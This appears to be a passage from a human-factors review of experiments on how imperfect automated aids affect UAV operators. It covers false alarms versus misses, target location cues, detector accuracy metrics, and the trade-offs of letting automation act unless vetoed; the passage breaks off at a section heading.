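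This also makes it harder to explain why the miss-prone aid hurt the search. Wickens and colleagues presume that pilots using it found fewer targets because they looked at the gauges instead. But these pilots looked at the target window only 4.5 percentage points less of the time than unaided pilots did, while the share of targets they found was 28 points lower. Either the sample was too small to estimate these effects properly, or the pilots also searched less effectively while looking at the terrain, perhaps because they were partly thinking about the gauges.

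### How firm the eye-tracking results are

The published test statistics imply that most of the analyses covered only about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. Each pilot faced ten failures, divided between two levels of workload, so each detection rate under high workload is based on a few dozen failures at most.

Several of the *p*-values are also one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction and are half as large as two-sided values. The difference in fault detection between the two imperfect aids (42% against 58%) has a one-sided *p* of 0.04, or about 0.07 two-sided. The difference in gaze on the target window has a one-sided *p* of 0.06. The differences in the time to the first look (*p* = 0.004) and in response times under high workload (*p* < 0.01) are harder to attribute to chance. The study therefore supports the prediction about false alarms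 and compliance much more strongly than the one about misses and reliance.

The gaze shares in each group add up to between 104% and 111% rather than 100%, so differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight. Under high workload, unaided pilots took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to report a failure. Pilots would hardly have reported failures before looking at the gauges, so the two averages must cover different sets of failures.

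Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took about 19 seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect aid, but only 11.5 seconds longer to first look at the gauges. Wickens and colleagues infer that pilots spent the remaining 7.5 seconds examining the gauges to check that the alert was true. But they do not explain how they timed failures that a pilot never reported. If they counted each as the full 30 seconds, the 58% of failures that went unreported would account for about 17 seconds of this group's 23-second average. The delay would then mostly reflect pilots who did not respond.

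### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms directed 11.3% of their gaze at the gauges, about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid and nearly as much as those with no aid. They looked this much even though the aid announced almost every failure. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the aid in general, including when it was silent. However, the aid also missed one failure, which gave the pilots a legitimate reason to check the gauges.

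Dixon and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately. They used two aids that were 60% reliable and made 32 errors each, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The first aid never missed an event, so its silence was as trustworthy as a perfect aid's. Thirty-two students each worked with one of these aids, a perfect aid or no aid, and knew which kind of error to expect.

The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they monitored a gauge lower on the screen. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and the student had to work out whether the total lay within a range that changed on every trial, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and half of them included a failure that began 5 to 12 seconds in. The aid announced a failure by saying "one". At the end of each trial,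 the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at how well the students tracked the target before any failure or alert had occurred.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
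| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

(The text of the technical report gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts its statement that the perfect aid may have improved tracking. The table assumes that they were swapped by mistake.)

Students whose aid gave false alarms had about two and a half times the tracking error of those with a perfect aid. The difference remained in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent. Misses had no comparable effect on compliance, as students with a miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as those with a perfect aid. Misses therefore affected behaviour only while the aid was silent, whereas false alarms also affected it during alerts.

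Students who received false alarms still reported 93% of the failures that the aid announced, but they took much longer, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Their checks were not very good, as they wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures that it missed, but they also reported a failure in 18% of the trials where there was none and the aid was rightly silent.

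All the response times are surprisingly short for a gauge that operators must do arithmetic to read, so the differences between groups are more informative than the absolute values.

### Why false alarms might spoil the silence

One of the three explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is simply interruption. The aid with false alarms gave spoken alerts in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one, and a sudden sound draws attention whether or not the alert is correct. Colcombe, a doctoral student of Wickens's, found some support for this in a study of conflict alerts. Aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and poorer working memory, and audible alerts tended to draw people's attention quickly to the alerted task at the expense of their other work.

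Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Someone who checks a false alarm discovers the error at once, whereas a miss may not be noticed until the end of the trial, or ever. Because false alarms are more noticeable, they may lower people's trust in the aid as a whole, so that people no longer distinguish between its alerts and its silence.

The remaining explanation is that people read the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the students who received false alarms were slower to decide. But reading the gauge early would have been sensible in this experiment, since an alert came in nine trials out of ten, usually within 12 seconds, and checking each one required a difficult reading. A student who prepared this way might still have trusted the aid's silence completely. The poorer tracking would then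 result from low compliance, not from distrust of the silence. The silent trials cannot rule this out, because the students did not know in advance which trials would be silent and each had only eight of them.

The explanations predict different behavior outside the laboratory. If alerts are an hour apart, few operators will spend that time preparing for the next one, and interruptions will be rare. Operators would then check more often when no alert is sounding only if they had lost trust in the system generally.

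The pattern shows that reliance and compliance are not fully independent. Dixon and colleagues also warn that it does not prove the two involve separate mental processes, because a single process could produce the same results.

### Differences between people

People can also react to the same aid in opposite ways, which averages can hide. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, suspected that this might be why earlier experiments produced conflicting results about independence. They had 24 students play a tank gunner who also had to operate a ground robot. Like UAV supervision, this task requires dividing attention between aided and unaided work.

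In each 15-minute run, the tank drove past ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians, and the student had to find both. An aid indicated the direction of enemies through a vibrating belt and an icon on the screen. Meanwhile, the student either watched the robot's video, examined still images from it, or drove it by joystick, and also answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. For half the students, the aid announced all ten enemies but also gave eight false alarms, while for the other half it announced only two enemies but gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence also counted ten occasions without an enemy, so both aids were right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%.

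The aid never announced civilians, so the number of civilians the students found roughly indicates how much they looked at the scene around the tank. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Chen's later account of this work, also describes an experiment in which 20 other students had an aid that made no errors. With the aid, they found far more enemies and drove the robot better, but they overlooked more of what it did not cover, finding only 28% of the civilians, compared with 45% without it.

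With the imperfect aids, the students' average performance only partly matched Meyer's model. When they drove the robot, the most demanding of the three jobs, they found 77% of the robot's targets if the gunnery aid gave false alarms and 64% if it missed enemies. This fits the model's prediction that misses harm other tasks. The type of error made no difference when they only watched the robot's video, and when they examined its still images, they tended to do better with the aid that missed enemies.

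The students had also filled in a questionnaire about how well they could focus their attention and switch it between tasks. Those with low scores found more enemies with the aid that gave false alarms than with the one that missed enemies. Chen and Terrence think these students found it hard to do several things at once and so relied on whichever aid they had. This worked well when the aid alerted them to every enemy, but not when it missed eight out of ten. Students with high scores apparently preferred to rely on their own ability. They followed fewer alerts when many were false, and kept searching when the aid often missed enemies. Yet both groups rated their trust in the aid about equally.

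This is a plausible account of who over-relies on an aid, but the evidence for it is thin. Splitting 24 students by aid and by questionnaire score leaves about six in each group, and the questionnaire measures what people believe about their attention. In the 2008 report, high scorers found more enemies with the miss-prone aid, but in Chen's later account of the same experiment, they did about equally well with both aids. For the civilians, Chen and Terrence report that the effect of the aid's errors depended significantly on the questionnaire score, but the test statistic they give corresponds to a *p* of about 0.08. The best evidence that low scorers relied more on the miss-prone aid as their workload rose comes from seven people.

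Users of the miss-prone aid also searched for enemies themselves. On average, they found 50% to 61% of the enemies, depending on the robot task, while the aid announced only 20%. The experiment had no unaided group, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have done better without the aid.

### Errors that are equally easy to notice

If false alarms do more damage only because people notice them more, the difference should shrink when both kinds of error are equally obvious. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made them equally obvious in an experiment with 68 participants, more than in any of the studies above. Participants monitored simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms.

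Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount on several measures, but participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss collisions and relied more on the one that tended to give false alarms, as Meyer's main predictions held. Two people can evidently trust an aid equally and still use it quite differently, depending on whether they doubt its alerts or doubt that they are safe when it gives none. A questionnaire about overall trust would not detect this difference.

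The result does not settle whether reliance and compliance are independent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people rely on an aid's silence 95% of the time when the aid is perfect, 80% when it gives false alarms, and 50% when it misses events. They would rely more on the aid with false alarms than on the one with misses, as Jackson and colleagues found, but false alarms would still have reduced reliance, as Dixon and colleagues found. The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that each kind of error mainly affects the response that Meyer's model links it to, and that false alarms also reduce reliance somewhat.

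Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. One bad alerting system could therefore reduce the benefit that an operator supervising several UAVs gets from the good ones.

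### Which errors do more harm

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are more harmful than misses. Their gauge task clearly supports this, since students whose aid was prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than those whose aid was prone to misses. They also tracked worse, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the eye-tracking study, pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms caught fewer faults under high workload, while those whose aid was prone to misses found fewer camouflaged targets. Which aid was worse depends on how much a fault matters compared with a target and, for Chen and Terrence's students, also on who was using the aid.

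In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, misses were unusually easy to compensate for. Failures occurred in half of all trials and the students knew the aid would miss many of them, so regular checks were worthwhile. An operator who checks for a fault that occurs once a month will find nothing almost every time, and is unlikely to catch 95% of what the aid misses.

The experiments also compare similar numbers of false alarms and misses, but when targets or faults are rare, a designer may have to accept many more false alarms to prevent one miss. In the earlier invented example, one image in a hundred contains a target, and the aid detects 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other images. If the aid's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to detect 95% of targets would flag 10% of the other images. Over 2,000 images, the aid would find one more target and give about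 99 more false alarms, and the share of its alerts that were true would fall from about 15% to 9%. The designer needs to know whether those 99 false alarms do more harm than one miss. An experiment with 32 of each cannot answer that, even if it shows that a single false alarm does more harm than a single miss.

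## Target detection aids that announce a target and aids that show where it is

A pilot who hears a gauge alarm knows where to look, because the gauges stay in one corner of the screen. But a target can be anywhere in the terrain, and an operator supervising several UAVs may not know which aircraft has it in view. An aid can therefore detect a target correctly and still leave the operator to do most of the searching.

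### What each kind of signal saves

A presence alert means only that a target is somewhere in view. A more specific signal identifies the video feed that contains the target, and a location cue marks the target's position.

An invented example gives an idea of how much this matters. An operator watches four feeds, each of which takes 5 seconds to scan. They scan one feed after another, finish each before starting the next, and recognise any target they come to. The target is equally likely to be in any of the four, so after a true presence alert the search takes on average

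(5 + 10 + 15 + 20) / 4 = 12.5 seconds.

After a false alert there is nothing to find, so the operator scans all four feeds.

| Signal | Search after a true signal | Search after a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| "Target somewhere in view" | 12.5 s on average | 20 s |
| "Target in feed 3" | at most 5 s | 5 s |
| Box around the suspected target | about 1 s | about 1 s |

The calculation is a version of a standard model of visual search that Warden (2024) describes in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*. If there are *N* objects and each takes *t* seconds to inspect, the predicted search time is *a* + *tN*/2 when the target is present and *a* + *tN* when it is absent, where *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. On average, people find a target after inspecting half the objects, but they must inspect them all to be sure there is none. The model does not account for features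 that make a target stand out, such as a bright colour, but Warden considers it a reasonable approximation.

If *p* is the positive predictive value of a presence alert (the chance that it is true), the average search in the example takes 20 − 7.5*p* seconds. That is 12.5 seconds for a perfect aid and 18.9 seconds for one whose alerts are true 15% of the time, like the aid in the earlier example with 1,000 images. That aid gave 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. The operator would spend about 18.5 minutes searching after them if they were presence alerts covering four feeds, but only about one minute if each came with a box. Presence alerts are useful mainly because an operator who trusts the aid not to miss targets can do something else when there is no alert.

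The aircraft also keep moving during the search. If the target stays in view for only 10 seconds after a presence alert, the operator will reach it in time only if it is in one of the first two feeds they scan, so they will miss half of the targets that the aid detected. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) asked 24 people at a US Air Force base to find military vehicles and similar targets, without an aid, in one-minute videos from a small UAV. The longer a target stayed in view, the more often people detected it, with a correlation of 0.70.

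Real operators also overlook targets, which makes a presence alert hard to judge. Suppose that half of the alerts are true and that the operator spots 75% of the targets that are there. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a target was present after all, given that the operator searched every feed and found nothing, is

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2.

One in five fruitless searches is then the operator's own miss, but to the operator it looks exactly like a false alarm. The operator finds a target after only 37.5% of alerts and may conclude that the aid is worse than it is. With a box, the operator can examine the object that set off the aid and usually tell whether the aid was right.

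### Experiments with presence alerts

Few UAV experiments have tested aids that announce a target without locating it. Gauge alarms are well studied, but they are a poor substitute because the operator already knows where the gauges are.

Levinthal and Wickens (2006) used the task closest to the one in the example. Their participants supervised two or four simulated UAVs with a target detection aid that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. One version of the 60% aid missed three targets for every false alarm, and the other gave three false alarms for every miss. Participants responded more slowly with the aid that was prone to false alarms than with either of the others, and Levinthal and Wickens judged it the most disruptive. Long searches after false alarms could explain this, but Meyer's model predicts the same result for any alert that people have learned to doubt. Even the best aid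 was wrong 10% of the time, so the experiment cannot show how much more a perfect one would have helped.

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied an aid that looked for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated UAV. The aid improved performance even when it was only 60% reliable, well below the 70% at which aids supposedly start to help. The detection task was very difficult, unlike those in the group's earlier experiments, so the operators had more to gain from even an unreliable aid.

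The researchers also varied how much priority participants gave to the detection task over a concurrent one. When the aid was prone to false alarms, paying more attention to it worsened the combined performance of operator and aid. One possible reason is that operators who take every alert seriously accept more of the false ones. Whatever the reason, telling operators to pay closer attention to their aid is not a safe remedy for its errors.

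A direct test would compare a perfect presence alert, an imperfect one and a location cue in the same multi-UAV task. Without such a test, the times in the invented example are only predictions. Operators would probably be less willing to search all four feeds after a run of false alerts than the example assumes.

### Why boxes did not help in an Air Force experiment

Researchers have studied location cues more than announcements, but the cues gave no benefit in one of the experiments closest to the UAV supervisor's job. In this second experiment by Carretta and colleagues, 18 people searched simulated video from one, two or four small UAVs that flew along city roads. Each five-minute video showed 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open.

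Six people had no aid. The other twelve had an aid that drew the corners of a magenta square around suspected targets. Six of them had a better aid, which marked nine of the ten targets in each video and two other vehicles. The other six had a poorer aid, which marked six of the ten targets and five other vehicles.

| | No aid | Poorer aid | Better aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes per video | none | 6 | 9 |
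| False boxes per video | none | 5 | 2 |
| Share of boxes that were true | n/a | 55% | 82% |
| Targets found, one video | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Targets found, two videos | 96.7% | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Targets found, four videos | 91.5% | 89.6% | 91.3% |

Both aids drew 11 boxes per video. Nine of them marked real targets with the better aid, and six with the poorer one. The better aid's overall reliability was 98.8% and the poorer one's was 96.4% if correctly unmarked vehicles are counted, or 75% and 40% if they are not.

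All three groups found about 95% of the targets overall and rated their workload about equally. They also very rarely mistook another vehicle for a target, so they must have rejected nearly all the false boxes, which is easy to do by checking whether the boxed car's tailgate is open.

Carretta and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when a task is so easy that people score close to the maximum without help. With one video, unaided participants found 97.5% of the targets, so even a flawless aid could have added only 2.5 percentage points. With four videos, it could have added 8.5. But each group had only six people, and their scores varied, so a gain would have had to be about 5 points to be statistically reliable. Even with four videos, an aid would have had to eliminate more than half of the misses to produce a gain that large.

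Real video is harder to search. In another of their experiments, 16 people searched four real videos without an aid and found only 68% of the targets. If an aid marked 90% of those targets, and people accepted every true box and found 68% of the unmarked targets, they would find 97% in all, a gain of nearly 30 points. The targets in the real videos were different, so this is not an estimate of how much the magenta boxes would have helped there, but it gives an idea of how much benefit could have been missed because the simulation was easy.

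The other explanation is that people had to look at a feed to see the box in it, so they still had to keep scanning all four. The aid showed exactly where a target was but did not alert people that there was one, whereas a presence alert does the opposite. Carretta and colleagues suggest that future aids should use sound or touch to direct the operator to a possible target.

Their proposal suits a task with four feeds. A spoken "feed three" would direct the operator to the right picture, and a box would then show the right vehicle. A plain tone might be enough if boxes accompanied it, because checking each feed for a box takes much less time than searching it for a camouflaged target. False boxes would be more disruptive, however, because a tone would interrupt the operator for each one, whereas participants in the experiment came across them during a search they were already doing. With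 four videos, either aid would have sounded 44 times in five minutes, or about once every seven seconds.

With four videos, the poorer aid marked 24 of the 40 targets, but its users found about 36. So they found at least 12 of the 16 unmarked targets and were evidently still searching for themselves. The better aid marked 36, and its users also found about 36 or 37. They could have done this by clicking on the boxes that marked real targets and hardly searching, or by searching as thoroughly as everyone else and overlooking a few boxes. Carretta and colleagues do not report marked and unmarked targets separately, so the detection rates do not show which happened. But users of the better aid rated their workload at 54, almost the same as the 55 of those with no aid, which suggests that they had not given up searching.

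There is some evidence that touch can help. Chen's tank gunners found more enemies with their vibrating belt and on-screen icon than unaided, though the experiment does not isolate the belt's effect. Warden's experiments tested a related idea by combining a general cue to a target's direction with a precise cue to its position. The combination helped most when people wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on only part of the wearer's view. If a target is outside the headset's field of view or on another monitor, a precise mark is useless until the person turns towards it.

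### How many false boxes an operator can tolerate

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) used a much harder task. Twelve observers looked for a mobile missile launcher in ground maps made by an aircraft's radar. Every map also contained two support vehicles, one of which the researchers had chosen because it resembled the launcher. The observers saw each of 180 maps twice, once with four boxes drawn from a detector's output and once without boxes.

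The boxes made the observers more confident, but not faster or more accurate overall. Higher confidence alone can do harm, because an operator who feels surer of a target may be more willing to fire on it.

The flat average combined two opposite effects. When all four boxes were false, the observers did worse than with no aid. They did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles, even though only one vehicle was the target. A likely reason is that the vehicles were generally within 150 feet of one another, on a map about 2,000 feet across. An observer who searched within 150 feet of a support vehicle would cover less than 2% of the map and would probably find the launcher there. A box on the wrong vehicle would usually be counted as an error, but it narrows the search almost as well as a correct one. Boxes scattered over trees and bushes lead the observer to search places where there is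 nothing to find.

Every map contained a launcher, so the observers never had to decide whether one was there. The experiment therefore measures how much location cues help when observers already know a target is present. In a real mission, most images would contain no target, and when false boxes appeared on them, observers would also have to decide whether to keep searching.

See and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues that varied the number of false alarms directly. Operators designated targets on radar images, either alone or with a system that screened the images for them. They had a 67% chance of designating the target correctly without the system, and the same chance when it gave three false alarms per image. The chance rose to 90% with one false alarm per image and to 93% with none, but the difference between 90% and 93% was not statistically reliable.

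By this measure, a perfect location aid was hardly better than one with a single false alarm per image, but one with three gave no benefit. See and colleagues' own result is consistent with this, since at least three of their four boxes always marked something other than the launcher, and their observers gained nothing on average. How many false alarms an aid can produce and still help will depend on how long each false box takes to reject. In Carretta and colleagues' easy simulation, people dismissed five false boxes per video without measurable loss.

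### Targets that no cue marks

A correct location cue can also worsen performance. Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated UAV and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues marked some of the targets and were correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called *attentional tunnelling*. Less reliable cues gave less help in finding expected targets, but people using them overlooked fewer unexpected ones, presumably because they searched more of the terrain themselves. Yeh and Wickens also showed the terrain at two levels of realism. When the cues were reliable, people relied on them more if the images were more realistic, although the realism of an image is no evidence that a cue is correct.

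The experiment is small, but Chen's gunnery study, with a different task and different participants, found the same kind of drop in detection for civilians, whom the aid did not mark. Each of Warden's three experiments included an uncued target that was less expected but more important than the routine ones. The results suggested that cues made people miss this target more often, though Warden describes this only as a trend.

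Perfect automation is therefore perfect only at the task it was designed for. An aid trained to find tanks can mark every tank without error and still reduce the chance that the operator notices a convoy of refugees. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much the unmarked objects matter. Suppose a mission includes 20 expected targets and one unexpected one, and that cues raise the chance of finding each expected target by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of finding the unexpected one by 40. The operator then finds four more expected targets on average and 0.4 fewer unexpected ones. The aid does more harm than good if the unexpected target matters more than ten times as much as an expected one, which is quite possible for a surface-to-air missile site or a group of civilians.

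A presence alert might cause less tunnelling, because the operator still has to search everything in view and may notice other things. The extra 12.5 seconds would then have some benefit. This is speculation, however, and an operator looking for an announced tank may overlook the convoy just as easily.

### Following a cue to the wrong object

A cue can also mark the wrong object. An operator who checks it loses a little time, but one who accepts it may report or attack something that is not a target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, compared how often people make this error with different kinds of cue.

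The 56 participants wore an augmented-reality headset in a room with 48 objects. Before each trial they saw the object they had to find. They then searched either unaided or with one of three cues. An arrow pointed at the suspected target wherever the wearer turned, a small map showed its position from above, and an icon showed what it looked like but not where it was. The cue was always right for one group and indicated the wrong object on 17% of trials for the other.

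The arrow and the map helped more than the icon. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with cues that were always correct, the arrow saved about five seconds per search, the map about four, and the icon about one. Map users had to work out how a position on a flat plan corresponded to the room in front of them, and icon users still had to search for a match.

The cues ranked differently on trials where they were wrong. The most effective cue was also the one people most often followed without examining the object it indicated. Warden and colleagues expected this from earlier work, including an experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. In that experiment, an arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display when the cue was right, but misled them more when it was wrong.

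The search model suggests one reason why good cues encourage this. Warden and colleagues calculate from the earlier experiment that inspecting and rejecting an object took about 0.33 seconds, and that confirming the target and responding took about 4.6 seconds. A perfect cue cut search time from about 10 seconds to about 5, nearly all of which was spent confirming and responding. As cues improve, checking them makes up more of the remaining work, and people can go much faster only by skipping the check.

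Checking would have cost little overall. Assume that a careful person rejects a wrong object in 0.33 seconds and then searches as if unaided, for a total of 10.3 seconds. With a cue that is wrong 17% of the time, the average search would take

0.83 × 4.9 + 0.17 × 10.3 ≈ 5.8 seconds.

This is less than a second longer than with a perfect cue and more than four seconds shorter than with no cue. Following a cue without checking it therefore reduces accuracy and saves little time, at least when people can recognise the target once they look at it. On blurry UAV video, confirming a target may take longer, and operators may be more tempted to skip the check.

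Warden's later experiments used a flat display, a headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. In all three, people tended to follow wrong cues, slightly more often when a general and a precise cue agreed. This complicates designs that combine a sound with a box, because the operator may take the two signals as independent confirmation even though both come from the same detector and are wrong together.

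None of these participants was supervising a UAV, and their aid always indicated some object, so it gave no information about whether a target was present. The results still help explain why Carretta and colleagues' participants were not misled. Those participants also saw precise marks, many of them false, but they could check each one at a glance and were searching the whole scene anyway.

### How accurate aerial detectors are

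How often operators see false boxes depends on the detector. In 1997, See and colleagues wrote that algorithms performed poorly with unpredictable backgrounds and with targets seen from different angles, and that loosening their criteria often produced too many false alarms for them to work without a person. Today's detectors are mostly neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images. They are far more capable, but they still perform poorly on small objects seen from high altitude because a target that covers only a few pixels has little detail to distinguish it from the background.

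The accuracy of current aerial detectors varies with the size of the targets, the height of the camera and how closely the terrain resembles the training images, so there is no single figure that a UAV supervisor could use. Warden and colleagues justified their experimental setting partly by suggesting that a 17% error rate might be typical of many automated systems in use, but they did not measure that rate in aerial detectors.

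Published scores also measure something different from what the operator experiences. The usual one, *average precision*, combines results over all possible thresholds. Suppose an image contains four targets, and a detector ranks seven suspected objects from most to least certain.

| Objects marked so far | Latest object | Share of marks that are true | Share of targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target | 100% | 25% |
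| 2 | target | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | not a target | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | target | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | not a target | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | not a target | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | target | 57% | 100% |

In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of the third column over the rows where the detector found a target, here (100 + 100 + 75 + 57) / 4 = 83%. But the operator works with one threshold. If the aid marks only the first two objects, it gives no false alarms but misses half the targets. If it marks all seven, it misses no targets, but three of its boxes are false. Average precision is 83% at both thresholds, although the two aids would affect an operator's search and trust quite differently.

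Benchmarks can also be stricter than an operator would be. They usually count a box as correct only if it overlaps the true outline by enough, often at least half of the total area the two cover. If a target is 10 pixels square and the box is 3 pixels off both sideways and vertically, the overlap is 49 pixels out of 151, or 32%. The benchmark records a miss and a false alarm, though anyone who looked at the box would see the target. The same 3-pixel error on a target 100 pixels square leaves an overlap of 89%. Scores for small objects can therefore understate how useful a detector would be as a location aid.

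On video, the error is in the opposite direction. At 30 images per second, a seemingly rare false box, on one image in a thousand, would appear every 33 seconds on one feed and about every 8 seconds across four. Designers can suppress many of these by requiring a detection to persist over several images before the aid signals. This also delays true alerts, and it doesn't suppress persistent errors, such as a barn that looks like a tank in every image.

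## Aids that recommend or take decisions

An aid that draws a box around a suspected tank leaves the operator to decide what to do. Other aids recommend a route, a target label or a time to strike, and some also carry out the recommendation, so a wrong recommendation can become a wrong action. How easily that happens depends largely on what the aid does if the operator does nothing.

Thomas Sheridan and W. L. Verplank published a ten-point scale of automation in 1978, ranging from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human. UAV experiments mostly use five of these levels.

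| Arrangement | Level | If the operator does nothing | How the operator prevents a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 | Nothing happens | By deciding correctly unaided |
| Advice | 4 | Nothing happens | By choosing something else |
| Management by consent | 5 | Nothing happens | By withholding approval |
| Management by exception | 6 | The machine acts | By vetoing the action in time |
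| Correction afterwards | 7 | The machine has already acted | By reversing the action, if that is possible |

Researchers do not always use these names in the same way, and some apparent contradictions between their results come from that.

### When it pays to let the machine act

An invented example shows the trade-off between consent and exception. An aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong. The operator is too busy to look at 20 of them in time. Of the other 80, they approve all the right ones and recognise 60% of the wrong ones. The aid is wrong equally often whether or not the operator is busy.

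| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions carried out | 76 | 95 |
| Right actions lost because the operator was busy | 19 | 0 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Compared with management by consent, management by exception produces 19 more right actions and one more wrong one. It is the better choice unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a right one. In general, if the aid is wrong with probability *e*, the break-even ratio is (1 − *e*) / *e*, regardless of how busy the operator is or how well they recognise errors. With a perfect aid, exception never does worse than consent, so an experiment with perfect automation can show the benefit of exception but not the harm from its additional wrong actions.

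This assumes that people check equally carefully under both arrangements. If they recognised only 20% of the wrong recommendations under exception, because they expected the machine to act on its own, it would carry out 4.2 wrong actions instead of 2.6. The break-even ratio would fall from 19 to about 7. The case for exception therefore depends on how the arrangement changes the way people check, which only experiments can show.

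### Consent against exception with up to four UAVs

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Their 12 participants supervised one, two or four UAVs. The aid was either 100% or 95% correct, and the participants did not know which.

Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the operator approves, gave the highest performance and the best *situation awareness* (the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next). The usual explanation is that manual control does nothing to reduce a busy operator's workload, while management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it, lets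 the operator become less involved in the decisions. But the advantage of consent is not well established, because a second study, which Ruff published with other colleagues in 2004, did not find it.

An aid that is right 95% of the time is also hard to tell from a perfect one. If its errors come at random, there is a 36% chance that its first 20 recommendations will all be right. An operator would have to see 59 recommendations before the chance of seeing no errors fell below 5%. Until the first error, people with the imperfect aid have the same experience as people with the perfect one, so they have no reason to treat it differently. Comparing the two conditions therefore measures how people respond to an occasional unexpected error more than how they use an aid they know to be fallible.

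### Four UAVs and four kinds of decision support

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 12 people supervised four simulated UAVs on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were reserve officer trainees or serving air force officers. Each UAV had a planned route and had to hit each target within a 20-second window. Everyone flew two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a change of target, and one with 13.

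Three people worked at each level of support:

- The *manual* group had a table of target and arrival times.
- The *passive* group had the same information on a coloured timeline.
- The *active* group also had a computer that highlighted future periods when too much would happen at once, and recommended which target time to move.
- The *super active* group had the timeline, and the machine armed and fired the weapons. The operator could veto each action during the 30 seconds before it.

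The super active level is management by exception. Its users had the best average scores, and their UAVs spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busy session, they scored significantly higher than the active group (*p* = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the manual or passive group. In the quiet session, the groups' scores did not differ reliably. Part of the advantage was built in, because the automation fired on schedule without the operator having to remember, and this on-time firing counted towards the operator's score.

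The machine followed its plan, which could go out of date. Occasionally a chat message, accompanied by a sound, withdrew a target from the orders, and the operator had to make sure that nobody fired on it. The summary of the MIT report says that management by exception had more strikes on "friendly" targets, but the body of the report describes these mistakes as strikes on withdrawn targets. There were eight such strikes, one in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. The manual group made the most, so the exception group can have made no more than three, and the groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.878).

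Mitchell and colleagues attribute the exception group's strikes to complacency, and Cummings and Mitchell see evidence of automation bias. Either is possible, but the same operators also stopped the machine correctly 13 times. They clicked the veto box in only five of those cases. In the other eight, they made the extra effort to remove the target from the UAV's plan, which Mitchell and colleagues take as a sign that these operators understood the situation well. A few strikes by three people are too little evidence to show that management by exception causes over-reliance.

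How good management by exception looks also depends on the scoring. A wrongful strike lost the operator 45 points, the value of an average target, so the scoring treated striking the wrong target as about as bad as missing an average one. That ratio of about 1 is far below the break-even ratio for any reasonably accurate aid. All the scheduled targets together were worth roughly 855 points, so one wrongful strike lowered the score by no more than about 5%. Cummings and Mitchell sensibly doubt that management by exception is acceptable for releasing weapons, even though it raised overall performance, but think it may suit reconnaissance, where a wrong action does less harm.

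### Why the recommendations made scheduling worse

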